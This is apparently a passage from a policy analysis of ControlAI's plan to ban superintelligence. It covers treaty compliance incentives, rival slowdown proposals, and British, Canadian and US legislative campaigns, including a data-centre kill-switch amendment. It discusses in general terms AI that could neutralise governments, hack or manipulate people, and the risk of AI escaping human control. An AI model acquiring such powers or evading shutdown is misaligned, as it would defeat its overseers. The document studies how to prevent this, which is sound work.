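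The MIRI agreement is the more consistent design for a twenty-year stop, because limits on hardware cannot hold that long while people remain free to develop methods that need less of it. It is also much harder to win support for. A yearly record of the smallest training run needed to reach a fixed set of abilities would help settle whether the stricter design is necessary, as would a separate record of how much extra computation per answer can improve a small model's performance. If the required training run shrank much more slowly once the largest experiments stopped, ControlAI's falling cap might be enough.

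### Would states comply?

The entrant who examined China concentrated on Phase 0 and the incentives of the people who would have to carry it out. The plan relies on independent national regulators, but Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Party and face pressure from central government, local government and business. The country's two main AI regulators enforce the rules in campaigns, and an outside report on AI safety in China called this enforcement "selective and uneven". The entrant imagined a regulator that begins honestly, overlooks a little underreporting, then accepts a doubtful test, and ends up knowing nothing about the country's most important project.

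Much enforcement would also fall to local officials, whom the system rewards for growth, investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might protect an AI company in the same way if it brought money and fame to their province. Inside the companies, oversight committees can be too weak to object. The entrant cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. A company like that could keep its paperwork in order while exceeding the limits.

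The last problem is defection, where a state breaks or leaves the treaty because it expects to gain. When the entrant wrote in 2025, China still had trouble making the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it had a strong reason to keep its access to foreign markets. That reason weakens as its own factories improve. The United States already leads in AI and may see little reason to sign at all.

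Let G be what a government expects to gain by cheating, p the chance that others catch it, and S the harm their sanctions would do. The government does better by complying when p × S is greater than G. As an invented example, suppose G is 50 and p is 0.8. If S is 100, the expected loss from cheating is 80 and the government complies. If domestic chip factories reduce S to 40, the expected loss falls to 32 and cheating becomes the better choice. If members also receive benefits worth 30, which a government loses if caught cheating, the expected loss rises to 0.8 × (40 + 30) = 56, and complying is again the better choice.

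This is why the entrant wanted rewards from the start, whereas the plan deals with defection only in Phase 1. The rewards could include advanced chips with built-in safeguards, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best models that had passed safety tests, and an early promise to share the profits of any safe and very powerful AI. Giftson also thought the plan gave states too few incentives to sign.

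The entrant recommended modelling the regulators on those in China's civil nuclear industry. China's two nuclear authorities are part of Party-led ministries, so they are not independent in the plan's sense, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors and have a good record. The treaty would require competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. International staff could supply local authorities with equipment and training, and observe their work in the process. Stronger central control might also help, although the entrant recognised that it would leave the treaty more exposed if the central government changed its mind.

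These are sensible changes, and most would improve the treaty in other countries too. In the United States, states also compete for data centres, and regulators also face pressure from politicians and large companies. The entrant thought the United States and the leading AI companies might be the greater obstacle to an agreement.

Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China jointly run the agreement they propose, and each could check the other through its own intelligence services. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* has a broader Executive Board, modelled on the UN Security Council, whose permanent members would hold vetoes. At the discussion that Wood chaired, an audience member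 objected that the veto had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear energy. Robert Whitfield, chair of trustees at the One World Trust, replied that governments would agree much sooner to a treaty that kept vetoes. He suggested a quick treaty for Phase 0 and a stronger one later.

Whether governments believe ControlAI's premise may matter more than any of these mechanisms. If a country's leaders think superintelligence would kill their own people too, G is negative and they have nothing to gain by cheating. If they think they could control it, G may be larger than any sanction. As a small trial, the United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres and let inspectors visit a few, a first step like those Scher and colleagues propose. If either country refused even this, every plan that depends on a treaty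 would look less likely to succeed.

### Prohibition or slower development

Other people who fear superintelligence would rather slow its development than forbid it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, has six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Both also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Kokotajlo said the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

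Leaders of AI companies have also moved in this direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in November 2026. He rejects a general pause, but would have the law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

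Some of this overlaps with ControlAI's plan, which would also let a regulator stop a training run. The plans differ when nobody knows whether a system is safe. *A Narrow Path* would stop a developer who cannot give a safety case from proceeding, whereas Amodei's proposals would let development continue unless the government finds a reason to block it. Amodei's waiting period is ninety days, compared with ControlAI's twenty years, and when it ends the AI may resume the work that ControlAI wants to ban. Plan A is closer to ControlAI in length, but its decade is for developing superintelligence gradually, while ControlAI's twenty years are for keeping everyone from building it.

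Supporters of slower development can point out that it requires less of governments and lets researchers learn from increasingly capable systems. It may also be more durable. Wood describes the worry that hardware and software will improve during a long pause until some rogue group can build superintelligence, so it would be better for a careful team to build it first. Wood doubts that a pause must be so short, because narrow AI could improve monitoring, and people may lose interest in building superintelligence once they understand the danger and see what safer AI can provide.

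Scher and colleagues object to waiting, because developers might pass the critical point before anyone noticed. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which is far more intrusive than controlling training alone. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

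They also doubt that AI will do the safety research. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Supporters of slower development need not rely entirely on AI for this research, but its help is what would make a delay of months worthwhile, since ninety days is very little time for human researchers without it.

Much of this disagreement is about whether there will be useful warning before AI becomes dangerous, and regulators could begin to test that now. Before each large training run, the developer and an outside team would record what they expected the new model to be able to do, then compare their forecasts with the results. If the forecasts were accurate over many training runs, supervised development would be much easier to defend, because a regulator could stop it before a dangerous step. Repeated errors would support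 ControlAI's view that nobody should take the next step yet.

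## From the plan to campaigns among lawmakers

In March 2025 ControlAI published *The Direct Institutional Plan* (DIP), which turns *A Narrow Path* into a campaign with two steps. First, campaigners design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. Then they explain the danger to everyone involved in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Anyone can do this in their own country without joining ControlAI. The group had already tried it in Britain. It says that more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those it briefed, gave their support in under three months.

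ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says a good plan must be strategic, public, scalable and democratic. "Strategic" means that the plan would solve the whole problem if it succeeded, and "scalable" means that extra people and money would keep making it stronger. Much of the essay argues that other groups fall short. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives its results to a company or a government, but nobody is obliged to act on them. Placing trusted people in influential jobs does not scale, because there are few such jobs and allies compete for them. The essay also criticizes researchers who feared extinction but avoided the subject in public. One example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote before founding Anthropic.

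The harshest criticism is of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. ControlAI accuses it of trying to ensure that developers it trusts build superintelligence first, without asking the public. ControlAI's evidence includes a grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat, and grants to organisations that place advisers in the US government.

METR's defenders could answer that ControlAI needs METR's work. ControlAI's draft bill for Britain, described below, would let inspectors test AI systems, and somebody has to develop the tests. A lawmaker's signature doesn't oblige a government to act either. Elected politicians run the congressional offices that take on the advisers. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, since voters can hardly judge a danger that experts discuss only among themselves.

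### What British lawmakers signed

The most detailed account of the British campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI began its outreach in December 2024 with about three staff working on it and no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

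About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not supported the cause before a meeting went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures even if each had been with a different politician who was not yet a supporter, so roughly 47 must have come by other routes, such as email. Members of the public sent over 10,000 messages through ControlAI's website tools, and these may account for five to ten of the signatures.

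The number of UK lawmakers backing the call had passed 100 by December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still put the number at over 125, so recruitment had probably slowed, though a few additions might not show in a rounded figure. By then ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany.

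These lawmakers endorsed much less than *A Narrow Path* proposes. The statement they signed says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. It does not mention a treaty, a twenty-year stop or limits on computing power, and it does not ask for a ban.

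An MP who wanted only compulsory safety tests could honestly sign this. A signatory need not even believe in the risk of extinction, because the statement only reports that other people do. But ControlAI's home page displays its supporters beneath a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that 125 lawmakers want a ban. Miotti does want one, and argued in an article of June 2026 for a treaty to impose it. California Insider quoted Miotti's demand for a prohibition alongside the milder statement.

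### How fast was the campaign?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment to be at or near the top for speed. Five of the eight are hard to rank against it because they collected something different, such as pledges from voters or memberships of parliamentary groups. The other three gathered the support of named parliamentarians for a specific demand:

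| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Months | Per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (climate change law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI looks less exceptional in the last column. Only about 46 of its signatories were MPs, and it recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. The post also puts ControlAI's support at 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, so the figure seems to include signatories from the devolved legislatures but leave the other members of those legislatures out of the total. For Westminster alone, the share is about 6.6 per cent.

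Three people gathered ControlAI's 125 signatures from scratch on a subject that was almost unknown, which is a good result even if it was not the fastest. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. By contrast, Eurosceptics had been demanding a referendum for years, and the Big Ask asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little.

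The post was written by members of the Torchbearer Community, who are not neutral. Their group works with ControlAI, and some of ControlAI's staff helped to found it. They disclosed this, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and relied partly on figures from its staff. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money, and evidence of fast recruitment is not enough to support that. The Big Ask had a government bill eighteen months after its launch and an Act of Parliament two years after that. Campaigns can also lose supporters, as the Conservative Environment Network did when it fell from over 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election.

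Ministers, who control most of the parliamentary time for legislation, heard far more from the industry than from ControlAI. Official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 record at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office. The authors say the comparison is lopsided because ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers and peers. But backbenchers can seldom pass a law that ministers oppose, and ControlAI soon met this obstacle.

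### Two debates and a kill switch

The House of Lords debated the dangers of advanced AI twice in January 2026. ControlAI led the effort behind both debates, according to lgonza and the co-author. On 8 January one peer spoke of extinction and feared that Britain might have only about five years to act, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2026). In the government's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), ministers pointed to research, citing the AI Security Institute's tests of new models and a fund of up to £15 million for work on keeping AI controllable.

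The debate on 29 January dealt with international agreement. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's transcript cited the Warnock committee, whose fourteen-day limit on experiments with human embryos helped set a standard abroad. The committee chose its limit well before the science made it urgent, and the speaker thought superintelligence was now at the same stage. The analogy is encouraging for ControlAI, but a company or state might expect to gain a great deal from superintelligence, while a laboratory gains little by breaking the embryo rule.

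In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him, and the amendment had eleven co-sponsors from several parties. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations empowering a minister to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister could have used this power only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and the result threatened a catastrophe.

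Much of NC12 was about preparing for a shutdown. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have gone to the High Court. Every six months the government would have reported on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could have been the first legal definition of superintelligence. That is a generous reading, because the words appear only in a list of subjects for the reports. The wording is nearly the same as Miotti's in December.

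The Commons reached the amendment, NC12, on 16 June 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security. Such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss this further. MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records, but they did not vote on NC12. The Bill then passed its third reading without it.

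Narayan's answer covers the order reasonably well but leaves out the drills and equipment that would determine whether an operator could obey it within minutes.

### The bill of September 2026

In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported that by July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading a push through ControlAI to have AI recognised as a security threat. On 8 September Sobel introduced a complete bill that ControlAI had written. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows which parts of *A Narrow Path* remained after two years of campaigning.

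The draft keeps the ban on superintelligence but redefines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would not have to measure intelligence, but the definition might cover an AI that was only very good at hacking, and it would exclude a highly intelligent system with no such powers.

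The draft also keeps the ban on AIs that improve AIs and extends it to AI that designs specialised chips. The ban applies when an AI system shapes the research and no person has approved the goals or methods before each important stage. Elsewhere the draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but that rule applies only to dangerous skills such as hacking. An engineer who approved an AI's research plans without reading them might therefore stay within the law.

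Restrictions on those dangerous skills replace much of the old licensing system. Besides hacking, the skills include manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering the training data. A developer who deliberately made a model materially better at one of them would commit the same offence as someone trying to build superintelligence. The maximum penalty for a person would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the fine could reach £2 billion, plus up to £2.7 million for each day the offence continued.

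This could stop much ordinary development. New general-purpose models are usually better at programming than earlier ones, and programming skill helps with hacking. A security firm that trained an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, might also violate the law, because the same agent could break into other people's networks. The law would apply only to work with a substantial part in Britain, but it would probably cover London-based Google DeepMind even if the company trained its models abroad.

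Several central features of the original plan are missing:

| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's brief | Draft bill of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences above fixed amounts of computing power | No licences or fixed amounts; large suppliers record who uses their computing power and why |
| Developers give a safety case | The minister explains to Parliament why the required precautions are adequate |
| Regulators independent of politicians | The Home Secretary holds the powers and may delegate enforcement |
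| A stop of twenty years | No end date |
| A treaty with a Commission and GUARD | A duty to seek a treaty with inspections, and to hold ministerial meetings twice a year |

The change of regulator is the oddest of these. *A Narrow Path* proposed protecting decisions about AI from political pressure, but the draft gives them to a politician, the Home Secretary. That may be easier to enact, because it needs no new institution, but a Home Secretary who wanted investment from AI companies could enforce the law weakly.

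The government would not support the bill. It did not think a ban was the right approach but was "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the bill would still force ministers to confront the threat, and he wanted AI safety on the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

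### Canada and the United States

Canadian lawmakers have come closer to endorsing ControlAI's real position. One ControlAI staff member met about 100 of them in nine months, and a statement that some signed in 2026 calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists as signatories Liberal and Conservative MPs, several senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of Bloc Québécois MPs. ControlAI counts more than 30 Canadian supporters, who may include Bloc members who did not sign individually.

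Lawmakers who sign the Canadian wording endorse the plan's central demand, a verified international ban, but not its compute caps or its institutions. ControlAI could learn a lot by asking its 125 British supporters to sign the same wording. If most agreed, what the home page implies about the British total would be accurate.

With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own ban on superintelligence. According to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would make the ban permanent, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Barrett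 (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level AI department.

The order of events follows ControlAI's recommendation of a national ban first and a treaty afterwards. ControlAI had also said that it was working with legislators abroad on similar bans. That is not enough to credit it with this bill, which uses a different definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI capable of disempowering humanity. The first part sets a far lower threshold than "greatly surpasses", and some people would say that existing models already meet it.

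Out-Law thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature. Its December survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three other proposals, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, whereas ControlAI proposes requiring a licence before training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

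By December the British government was also seeking an international agreement on AI, though not a ban. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Sobel had asked for something similar in September, but many others also wanted action on AI, and the timing alone does not show that ControlAI's campaign led to the proposal. Burnham wants the international principles to come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), while the DIP recommends the opposite order.
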